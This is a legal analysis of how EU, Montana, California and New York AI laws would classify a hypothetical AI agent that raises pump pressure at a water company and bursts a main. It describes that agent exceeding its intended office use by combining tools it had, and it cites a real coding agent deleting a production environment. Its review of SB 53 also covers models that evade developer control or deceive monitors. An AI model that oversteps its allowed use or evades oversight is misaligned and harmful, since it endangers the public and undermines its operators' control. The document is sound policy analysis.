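### Systems that providers present as fit for anything

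Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers providers whose materials describe a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without ruling out high-risk uses or setting consistent limits. The Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The system would then be classified as high-risk.

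The reasoning follows fairly naturally from Article 3(12), since a provider that advertises an agent for any job has specified any job as its use. Otherwise, the provider that described its product most vaguely would have the lightest duties.

The reference to foreseeable uses is harder to justify. A few lines earlier, the Commission places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but here it includes uses in that purpose because they are foreseeable. The two passages are consistent only if misuse means use that crosses a limit set by the provider. If a provider set no limits, no use of its system would then count as misuse.

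### The objection about ordinary assistants

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) considers what paragraph 12 means for products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and reads it as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, all of which relate to Annex III. DLA Piper doubts that an exclusion in the terms of service would be enough to rebut the presumption.

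BSA, a trade association for business software companies, objects to the whole approach. Its July response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that paragraph 12 and related passages effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems. Its September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's...* (2026), argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, and that the draft therefore replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability.

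BSA overstates what the draft asks for. The Commission wants providers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials, not to make every high-risk use impossible. But BSA has a stronger case for removing the words on feasible and foreseeable uses. If two providers described their agents in the same way, those words would make the more capable agent more likely to be classified as high-risk.

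The Commission's description of the high-risk class as "limited and proportionate" also supports the industry's position. The class would not be very limited if it included all the most popular assistants. Their providers would have to meet requirements for judging job applicants, borrowers and students, and for protecting water mains, even though most customers use the product to write emails.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the forum of outside experts that advises the Commission's AI Office, replies that BSA's side is objecting to something paragraph 12 does not contain. On this view, the paragraph covers providers that sell a system for every purpose and decline to exclude the high-risk uses. The large providers have shown they can exclude uses, because they trained their chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making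 instructions. They could therefore exclude the high-risk uses, comply for those uses alone, or treat the whole system as high-risk.

The comparison with bombs works less well for infrastructure. A request for bomb instructions is recognizably dangerous, but a command to raise a setting from 4 to 5 on "unit 14" looks like any other office task, and the agent may have no information showing that unit 14 supplies a hospital. A provider could prevent such commands more reliably by blocking connections to industrial control software or requiring an administrator to confirm them. This would still miss some cases, because an agent that operates a computer through its screen can open a control program like any other.

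abeldantas also describes Annex III as a list of cases in which AI judges people, such as hiring and credit. That fits most of the list, but not critical infrastructure, where the danger is physical. Most of the dispute over paragraph 12 concerns hiring, credit and similar uses, so it gives little guidance on pumps.

### Whether paragraph 12 reaches the pumps

Paragraph 12 can only add uses that Annex III already lists. For water, the listed use is as a safety component in the management and operation of the supply. So the Commission would have to treat the example agent's provider as intending some customers to rely on the agent to protect their pipes, not just to run their pumps.

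The July amendment makes that harder. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety function should be an intended purpose that the provider determines. The preamble also leaves out systems meant solely for user assistance or automation, which comes close to describing an office agent. A supporter of paragraph 12 could answer that a provider offering an agent for everything isn't offering it solely for assistance. But a court would probably give the preamble more weight, because the amendment is later than the draft and is law, while the draft is neither final nor binding.

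The use would also have to be foreseeable. The provider could point to the security agencies' 2025 advice against leaving safety decisions to large language models, and argue that no sensible utility would rely on one for those decisions. An authority could answer that the agencies gave this advice because they expected utilities to do so.

The European Commission gives two versions of the condition that the operator must be a critical entity. In one passage, a system is high-risk only if a critical entity uses it, and in others only if it is "intended to be used" by one. A company that sells to every office presumably intends to sell to critical entities too, so its system would easily meet the second version. Under the first, the classification would again depend on each customer's status.

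If paragraph 12 applies despite all of this, the high-risk category is broader than Annex III suggests. The classification applies to the product before the sale, so an agent that is high-risk because of its brochure is high-risk in both Version A and Version B, even though the company in Version B bought it for office work and may not have wanted a safety component.

If it does not, paragraph 12 could still help indirectly. An agent that its provider also promotes for screening job applicants could be high-risk for that reason alone. Its provider would then have to assess foreseeable misuse, build in logging and make the agent resistant to unauthorised use. The water company's copy would probably have the same logging and controls, because a provider is unlikely to maintain a weaker version for customers who don't use it for hiring. But the provider would test the agent on job applications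 rather than on pumps. An authority might also decide that the provider's duties cover only the uses that made the agent high-risk.

### A usage policy that excludes infrastructure

Providers can try to avoid this with a usage policy that forbids customers to connect the agent to critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 12, this ban is not enough if the provider's overall presentation or examples promote the excluded use. It should work if the rest of the provider's materials are consistent with it.

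BSA proposes a less demanding test, under which a general-purpose system would not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for particular high-risk uses. Such a statement would not ban those uses, so a waterworks could still use the system. It would also be true of nearly every general-purpose product.

The table assumes that paragraph 12 applies to infrastructure, that the water company is a critical entity, and that its managers have told the agent to protect the mains, as in one form of Version A.

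| What the provider's materials contain | Does the intended purpose include infrastructure? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| An offer of help with any task, and no exclusions | Yes | The agent's provider |
| A ban on infrastructure in the terms, and a customer story about a waterworks that uses the agent on its pumps | Yes | The agent's provider |
| An offer of help with any task, and a note that the provider did not design the agent for infrastructure | Probably yes under the draft, no under BSA's proposal | The agent's provider, or the water company under BSA's proposal |
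| Office tasks only, and a ban on infrastructure throughout | No | The water company |

In the last row, the ban moves the duties to the customer that ignored it. The ban also removes the original provider's usual duty under Article 25(2) to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, because that duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The water company would have to document the risks of a model whose training it knows nothing about, with no right to the provider's help.

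That gives a utility a strong reason not to use such an agent, which may be the right outcome. But it does not help a utility that has not read the policy.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), the rule behind the last row, a deployer or anyone else who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. In Version A, it would apply if the water company's managers told an office agent to stop a pump before a main bursts. The company would then have to do the provider's testing and paperwork before putting the agent to work.

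BSA argues that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use changes its purpose and should therefore be responsible under Article 25(1)(c). DLA Piper similarly starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". It also conflicts with paragraph 12, because a customer cannot change an agent's purpose to protecting water mains if the provider's brochure already covers that. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk.

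If a provider sells an agent without limits on its use and a customer has it control pumps, each could name the other as responsible. The European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that explain in more detail when each of the article's rules applies.

BSA argues on practical grounds that a single accountable provider serves regulators and users better than duties split between two companies. It has a point, since a provider has little control over what a customer connects. But BSA would make the customer the accountable company, and while a mid-sized water company can test how the agent handles its own pumps, it cannot correct a fault in the model.

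Version B is harder because it is difficult to say that either the administrator or the manager modified the agent's intended purpose. The administrator connected the engineer's account only so that the agent could read records, and the manager wanted only a shorter backlog. Neither decided that the agent should run pumps, let alone protect the mains.

The contrary argument is that companies shouldn't be able to avoid the Act by not thinking about what they connect. An authority could infer a purpose from conduct, and giving the agent an account that can control pumps is evidence of what the company was prepared to let it do. This argument gets stronger over time. If the agent changes pump settings again the following week, and the manager notices and keeps sending it pressure complaints, Version B has become something like Version A without a formal decision. Even then, the company would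 have given the agent a repair job, which is not a safety function under the Commission's draft.

Under Article 25, an AI agent cannot be the party that changes a system's purpose, because the article applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an agent is none of these.

### Agents that work together

A company might also try to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a high-risk job into harmless parts. The water company could use one agent to read the pressure sensors, another to judge whether a reading is dangerous and another to stop the pump. Under paragraph 75 of its draft, the European Commission would assess these agents as a single system. The same would apply to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

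Most of the paragraph seems to be about decisions about people. It refers to systems that materially influence an "individual decision", and its example is an application for public benefits. Stopping a pump is not such a decision, so an authority would do better to rely on the sentence about linked actions, which requires only a high-risk purpose.

That sentence fits the three agents in Version A. In Version B, one agent reads a ticket, finds a pump, raises its pressure and closes the ticket. These linked actions are dangerous in combination, but paragraph 75 requires them to serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. It does not cover Version B, where nobody had such a purpose, although it does stop a company from hiding one by dividing it up.

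BSA complains that paragraphs 75 and 90 could make the developer of a low-risk product responsible for what other companies build with it. Under paragraph 90, a component that does only a narrow procedural task loses its exemption from the high-risk class once it becomes part of a complex system. For example, a small firm might sell software that turns handwritten meter readings into tables, and a water company might feed those tables to the agents that run its pumps. In that case, BSA would leave responsibility with the water company under Article 25.

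For most such firms, the fear looks exaggerated. The exemption matters only to systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, and the meter software has no high-risk purpose. The firm has more reason to worry if it sells its software for every purpose, because paragraph 12 could then bring the software under Annex III and paragraph 90 would remove the exemption.

### Whether the Act is ready for agents

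The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions enough for agents. Its AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions from the public, says agents must already comply with the ban on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, with transparency rules if their providers intend them to interact with people. It adds that the autonomy and tool use of the model inside an agent can affect the separate duties on model providers. The service desk describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and says the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

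The Act applies to the agent in Version B, but if the agent is not high-risk, the Act requires hardly anything relevant to a burst main. The water company's staff would know they were dealing with an AI system.

Nannini and colleagues want providers to start with what an agent does instead of what kind of system it is. They say a provider should list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then work out which laws apply to each. In a table, they class an agent that restarts services, installs updates and manages tickets as high-risk if it works in critical infrastructure. Their paper dates from April 2026, a month before the Commission published its narrower draft.

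In Version A, such a list would be short and useful, and would include "changes pump settings". For Version B, the provider could write only "whatever the customer's accounts allow". The company would have to complete the list itself, and if it had tried, it would probably have noticed that the list included the pumps.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that limits on an agent must be enforced outside its model. A model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, whereas an agent with read-only access cannot delete anything. A read-only connection to the equipment records would have prevented the accident in Version B. But they derive this rule from Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and binds only high-risk systems.

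Their boldest conclusion concerns agents whose behaviour changes after the sale. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this to three sorts of change:

- An agent chooses among tools that the provider documented and tested. This is normal operation.
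- An agent keeps training on data from its customers. If the provider did not plan for this, it may be a substantial modification.
- An agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually alters what it does. This is the hardest case, because there may be no single moment of change.

A provider that cannot detect this last kind of change cannot show that its agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot meet the Act's requirements and so cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market. They call this the current legal position, but the July amendment has since postponed those requirements. They suggest making changes traceable by regularly saving records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with a baseline, and reassessing the agent if it has drifted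 too far.

At the water company, comparing the agent's behavior with its original assessment would help in Version A if the agent is high-risk. The agent might learn to balance pressure faster by opening valves through the maintenance system, a route nobody tested, and the comparison could show this. Version B is very close to the paper's hardest case, because the agent went beyond its documented use by combining tools it already had. But if the provider sold it as a product outside the high-risk class, there was no original assessment to compare it with.

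Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), of the AI policy organisation The Future Society, are more critical in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They think the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and find gaps in its treatment of performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

They argue that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes an output is either right or wrong, while many agents do work with no single correct answer, such as allocating housing assistance. This problem matters less for a pump schedule, because engineers can check whether the pressure stayed within its limits and the reservoirs stayed full. Their point about oversight applies more directly to pumps. The Act requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, but an agent may have no safe state to stop in. If someone halts the example agent between closing one valve and opening the next, a district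 may lose its water.

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose technical standards that deal explicitly with agents, and guidance from the AI Office for providers of the most capable models. The standards would help a provider that already knows its agent is high-risk, but would not change which agents count as high-risk.

In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The European Commission lists cloud computing as critical digital infrastructure. Even so, its draft would probably not classify a coding agent as high-risk at a cloud company that a member state had designated as critical, because writing and deploying code does not protect the data centre from physical harm. The draft's example of a high-risk system in a cloud centre is one that controls the fire alarms.

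Other EU laws cover only part of this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, covers software sold on its own. Nannini and colleagues point out that it protects systems against intrusion and manipulation, and cannot require that an agent do no harm in normal operation. They also think the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover an agent that is not part of a physical product. They conclude that no EU law requires providers of such agents to prevent that kind of harm before selling them. Version B involves that kind of harm, because nobody broke in and the agent was working normally when it raised the pressure.

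## Montana's law and California's bill on AI that runs infrastructure

The EU's high-risk category excludes an AI system that could burst a water main if the system wasn't intended to protect the pipes. Two American state legislatures have drafted rules aimed more directly at AI that controls infrastructure, whether or not it is intended for safety. Montana's rules, which became law in 2025, cover AI based on the kind of decision it makes. California's bill, which stalled in its second chamber, would have covered AI based on the kind of work it does.

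### Montana's duty and where it applies

Montana's rule is one section of the Right to Compute Act, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), which mainly limits regulation. The act protects the right to own and use computers, software and similar tools for lawful purposes. Any state or city restriction on that right must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". This is the highest standard of review that American courts use and is very difficult to satisfy, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

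Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) imposes the law's only duty on users of AI. When a "critical" AI system controls critical infrastructure facilities "in whole or in part", the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy. "In part" is broad, since an agent that sets one of a waterworks' thirty pumps controls part of the waterworks.

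The act takes its list of facilities from a trespass law. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) lists 22 kinds of site, including refineries, substations, regulated dams, prisons, water treatment facilities and pump stations. The trespass law also contains the federal test of whether losing an asset would debilitate the country, but uses it only to define "critical infrastructure". The 2025 act uses the separate term "critical infrastructure facility", so a pump station qualifies even if it serves only forty houses.

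The list was written for a trespass law, so it names places that people can enter without permission. Some pipelines and tanks count only if a fence encloses them or signs forbid entry, which is irrelevant to software. The list omits hospitals and banks. It includes the example company's pump stations, so whether the law applies there depends entirely on which AI is "critical".

### "Consequential decision"

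Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), AI is critical if it is "designed and deployed" to make a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. That part of the code does not define "consequential decision" or "substantial factor".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an act on discrimination by AI, defines both phrases. It defines a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer receives education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Montana's list of excluded technologies follows Colorado's almost item by item, so its drafters probably worked from Colorado's act or a bill modelled on it, but they left out the definition of a consequential decision.

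If the phrase keeps its Colorado meaning, Montana's section applies to almost nothing, because few systems both control infrastructure, as a pump controller does, and make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a mortgage. Prisons are an exception, because one system might both run the building and decide which inmates see a doctor.

On a strained reading, Colorado's 2024 act could have covered a decision to stop a city-owned pump. Stopping the pump affects the "provision" of water to everyone downstream, and water may be an essential government service. The state repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before it would have taken effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), rules out that reading by requiring the decision to be "made about a consumer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed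 and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The alternative is to read "consequential" in its ordinary sense, as describing a decision with important results. That is probably the better reading, because courts avoid interpretations that leave a section without effect. Under the act, the government also has a compelling interest in ensuring that an AI-controlled facility "develops a risk management policy", which suggests that legislators had machinery in mind. MultiState, too, reads the section as a narrow safety rule for critical decisions at vital facilities.

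The ordinary meaning is also hard to apply to a pump. Suppose the agent in Version A changes the pump settings 300 times a day. Nearly all of the changes are trivial, but one a year could burst a main. If a decision is consequential because of its actual result, the company won't know the law applied until a main has burst. If a possible result is enough, practically any control over a pump qualifies, and the word "critical" excludes very little.

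California's technology department asked 204 state bodies whether they used "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. All 198 that replied said no. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, finds this difficult to reconcile with the growing use of AI by agencies that manage infrastructure. Its examples include traffic signals that adapt to congestion. The definition may explain part of the result, because it focuses on decisions about people and these signals make no decisions about any particular person.

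### The exclusion for technology that uses natural language

Even if a pump setting counts as a consequential decision, Montana's definition still excludes several kinds of system. Some exclusions depend on the system's intended use, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for someone else's assessment. Others cover specific technologies, including databases, spreadsheets and cybersecurity tools.

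The last exclusion matters most for a general-purpose agent. It covers technology that communicates in natural language to give users information, makes recommendations, answers questions or "generates other content". The technology's acceptable use policy, the provider's rules for customers, must also prohibit generating unlawful content.

The water company could make a good case that its agent fits the exclusion. The agent writes in plain English, answers questions and drafts reports, and its provider very likely has such a policy. Colorado's 2024 act excluded similar technology "unless" it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision once deployed. Montana's drafters kept the exclusion but omitted that exception, which helps the company. Colorado also required the technology to communicate "for the purpose of" informing users, making recommendations and answering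 questions. In Montana's law that phrase seems to govern only the first item, so a system that merely "generates other content" could qualify whatever its purpose.

The opposing argument is that everything on the list produces words or other material for a person, while a command that raises the pressure at a pump controls equipment and is hard to call "content". If the exclusion covered every product built on a language model, the maker of a pump controller could escape the law by adding a chat window and a policy against unlawful content, although such a policy does nothing to make the pumps safer. A court would hesitate to accept that result. However, the exclusion applies to "a technology" rather than to a use of it, and the act's general purpose is to keep regulation narrow.

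Whether the exclusion applies would probably depend on the facts. In Version A, the company put the agent in charge of the pumps, and its ability to write reports is incidental. In Version B, the company bought an assistant to summarise tickets and answer questions, which is almost exactly what the exclusion describes. The exclusion is therefore strongest for the Version B agent, which nobody was watching.

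Colorado's 2026 replacement has a more careful exclusion. It protects a natural-language tool only if nobody contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and only if the use policy forbids that use. If Montana's law had similar wording about control of equipment, it would clearly cover Version A, because the managers configured the agent to run pumps. In Version B, lawyers would argue over whether connecting an engineer's account counts as configuring.

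### The shutdown rule that Montana dropped

Montana's bill started out much stronger. As Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to any AI system that controlled a listed facility, whether or not the system made consequential decisions, and had no exclusions. The deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to people within a reasonable time, and to consider what a shutdown might disrupt. Each year, the deployer would also have had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. The test would have given staff practice in running the equipment by hand.

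An amendment that Zolnikov requested in committee replaced all of this. It limited the section to "critical" AI and left a single duty, to develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system". Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists it under a title about requiring shutdowns.

The act requires deployers only to "develop" the policy, while the introduced bill also required them to implement and test it. The act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for lacking one, and it gives no one authority to check compliance. Writing the policy after deployment lets staff draw on experience with the system, but an agent can choose a dangerous pressure on its first day.

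The deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's or "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, which Colorado's act cites. Alternatively, a plan prepared "under federal requirements" is enough. Federal law already requires the example company to keep an emergency plan, and the company could argue that this plan satisfies Montana's section even if it never mentions AI. A court might require the plan to address the AI system's risks, but the sentence contains no such condition.

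The amendment may also affect later rules. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-run facilities among the compelling government interests, but the enacted text lists only the policy. If a Montana city now ordered a private water company to keep a manual override, the company could argue that the order restricts its computing. The city might still win, because the list of interests is open-ended, but it would have to meet the strict test.

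### California's definition by use

California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, does not use the word "consequential". AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) reproduces the last version, dated 17 July 2025. It defines a "covered AI system" as one that an operator "uses to operate, manage, oversee, or control access to critical infrastructure". This definition applies regardless of what the provider sold the system for, how autonomous it is or how important any single decision is. The bill adapts the federal definition of critical infrastructure to assets vital to the state, and its list of sectors includes water.

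CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows the stages by which McNerney arrived at this wording. An early version covered any operator "deploying artificial intelligence", which would have included a chatbot in the personnel office. The version of 7 July covered AI that "could materially impact critical infrastructure safety, security, or operations". Ten days later, the bill's coverage depended on what the operator used the AI for instead of what the AI could affect.

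The other half of the definition is much narrower, because it limits "operator" to state agencies. The California Department of Water Resources, which runs the pumping plants of the State Water Project, would have qualified, but private water companies and city waterworks would not.

### Approval before action, and the exception

The bill required each operator to have a person monitor a covered system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. At least one trained employee had to manage this oversight, assess the system every year and send a summary to the state's technology department.

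The approval rule had an exception for cases where the oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The agency then had to review the system's actions periodically instead. The Assembly's privacy committee defended this as flexibility for agencies in different circumstances. Some flexibility is necessary, since software that balances a power grid from moment to moment cannot wait for someone to approve its actions.

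But the exception depends on whether requiring approval disrupts the AI, regardless of whether going without approval endangers the public. Approval disrupts fast, busy systems most, so the agent that changes 300 settings a day would be the most likely to get an exemption. The agency's own staff would decide whether to grant it, and the bill did not require anyone outside the agency to agree. Real-time monitoring would continue, but a person watching a screen may notice a wrong pressure only after the agent has set it.

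The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimates that oversight might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and hire six people. A law that also bound every local water supplier would reach organisations with far fewer staff to spare.

The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Assembly's appropriations committee set it aside, then held it in committee on 13 August 2026, so it did not become law.

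McNerney had meanwhile tried a bill for electricity and gas utilities, SB 1011. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that it would have required testing before use and human oversight of high-risk AI decisions. According to the bill analysis *SB 1011* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2026), the state's utilities commission would have set standards for these companies' AI models and could have prohibited a model. The bill would therefore have covered private companies, but not water suppliers. McNerney had it moved to the Senate's inactive file in May 2026.

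### The example agent under both texts

The table includes the earlier drafts because the answers differ under them. For California, it assumes that a state agency runs the waterworks, since otherwise every answer would be no.

| | Montana, as introduced | Montana, as enacted | California, 7 July 2025 | California, 17 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, agent runs the pumps | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
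| Version B, office agent gains access | Covered, at the latest when it changes a pump | Doubtful | Covered once the account is connected | Doubtful |
| Version C, outsider's agent | Only the outsider has a duty | Only the outsider, if anyone | Not covered | Not covered |

In Version A, the definitions agree but the duties are very different. In Montana, the company would write a policy at some point after the agent had started work. In California, someone would have to approve each pump change, or review the changes periodically if approval slowed the agent too much.

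In Version B, nobody designed or deployed the agent to make decisions about pumps. But Montana's enacted text also covers a system that "is" a substantial factor in a consequential decision, whatever it was designed for, and the agent chose the new pressure itself. The natural-language exclusion probably still exempts the agent. The company could also argue that it intended the agent only for a narrow procedural task, summarising tickets.

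Under California's final text, whether the agent is covered depends on how "manage" is read. Sorting and closing repair tickets is part of managing a waterworks, so the agent may have been a covered system from its first day of use. A person would then have seen the proposed pressure change and could have refused it. But on that reading, any assistant that helps with maintenance paperwork is also covered, and the agency would need an annual assessment for each one. If ticket work does not count as managing, the agent falls outside the definition until the agency uses it on the pumps, which nobody knowingly did in Version B.

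The July 7 wording handles this case better. An agent with an engineer's account "could materially impact" the water supply, whatever the agency bought it for, so the duty would begin when the administrator connected the account. To comply, the agency would need to know what each of its agents can access. But the wording covers a very wide class of agents, which might include one that can access only the staff rota, if a missed shift could stop a pump.

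Montana's act has a strange result in Version C. It defines a deployer as anyone who "utilizes" an AI system, whether or not they run the facility. If an outsider's agent took over a pump station, the outsider would have to write a risk management policy, and the water company would not. The drafters evidently assumed that whoever uses the AI also runs the facility. California's bill avoids this result by binding only agencies that deploy a covered system themselves, so a victim of Version C would have no duty under it.

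One deleted part of the California bill might have covered that case. The July 7 version required any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report "AI adverse events". These included disruptions of more than an hour caused or worsened by the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The duty was not limited to state agencies or to a company's own AI, so a private water company might have had to report both Version B and Version C. It would generally have had 72 hours to report a significant disruption. An industry group led by TechNet objected that reports could expose confidential information and that the bill was vague about whom it bound. McNerney removed the reporting rules in the July 17 version, partly because they might conflict with other bills.

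## Frontier-model laws: definitions by computing power, capability and conduct

Frontier-model laws start with the AI model and apply whatever sector its users work in, unlike Montana's act and California's stalled SB 833, which start with a facility and then define the AI that controls it. A frontier model is one trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the companies that train such models bear nearly all the duties. California and New York have enacted laws of this kind, and the EU AI Act has similar rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

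Computing power mostly determines which companies these laws cover. Capability matters when the companies assess what their models could do. In the two American laws, a model's conduct also helps determine which incidents its developer must report.

### California's thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It is a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

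The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is also a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later training that materially changes the model.

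A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

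The water company is not a frontier developer. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition, which copies California's, leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models.

It is less clear whether a firm that retrains someone else's model is a frontier developer. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second firm adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither firm has, unless the second can count the first firm's operations as its own. The text would support either reading.

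### "Catastrophic risk"

SB 53 is concerned only with very large harms. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
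- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on unsupervised conduct depends on whether anyone was overseeing the model when it acted, whereas the ISO standard and the driving rules grade autonomy by what a system is designed to do without people. The same model could therefore meet the clause on one occasion and not on another.

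The clause's short list of crimes does not include criminal damage. An unsupervised agent that wrecks a city's pumps therefore meets the clause only if it carried out a cyberattack, which SB 53 does not define. Breaking in from the internet, as in Version C, surely qualifies. In Version B, the agent used a login the company had given it, and an engineer who carelessly set the same pressure would not normally have committed any of the listed crimes.

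Some harms do not count, including a fall in share prices and damage that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material. The provider in Version B could not rely on the second exception, because the agent chose the pressure, even though the pump software applied it.

### "Critical safety incidents"

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A frontier developer must report any such incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

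| Key words in SB 53 | Harm required |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training) | Death or bodily injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Apparently more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury |
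| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not come from a test designed to provoke it |

The Assembly committee reports that lawmakers narrowed some categories in an earlier version of the bill to incidents that actually cause harm, in response to opponents' concerns. They left the whistleblower protection broader. It covers safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

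### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines frontier models, large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and the four kinds of incident in almost the same words as California's law.

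New York cut a good deal from its law to match California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the removed provisions, including a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original law also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a usually smaller model to imitate a larger one. The new text is stricter on one point, because it lowers the threshold for "critical harm", which used to be 100 deaths or serious injuries.

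The remaining differences concern duties and enforcement more than definitions.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
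| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a statement and help pay for the regulator |
| Power to make further rules | No general power | The Department of Financial Services |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

### Two days without water

Suppose the provider of the example agent is a large frontier developer and the agent runs on one of its frontier models. A wrong pressure setting bursts a water main and leaves 40,000 people without water for two days. Nobody is hurt, and repairs and damage to flooded cellars cost $30 million.

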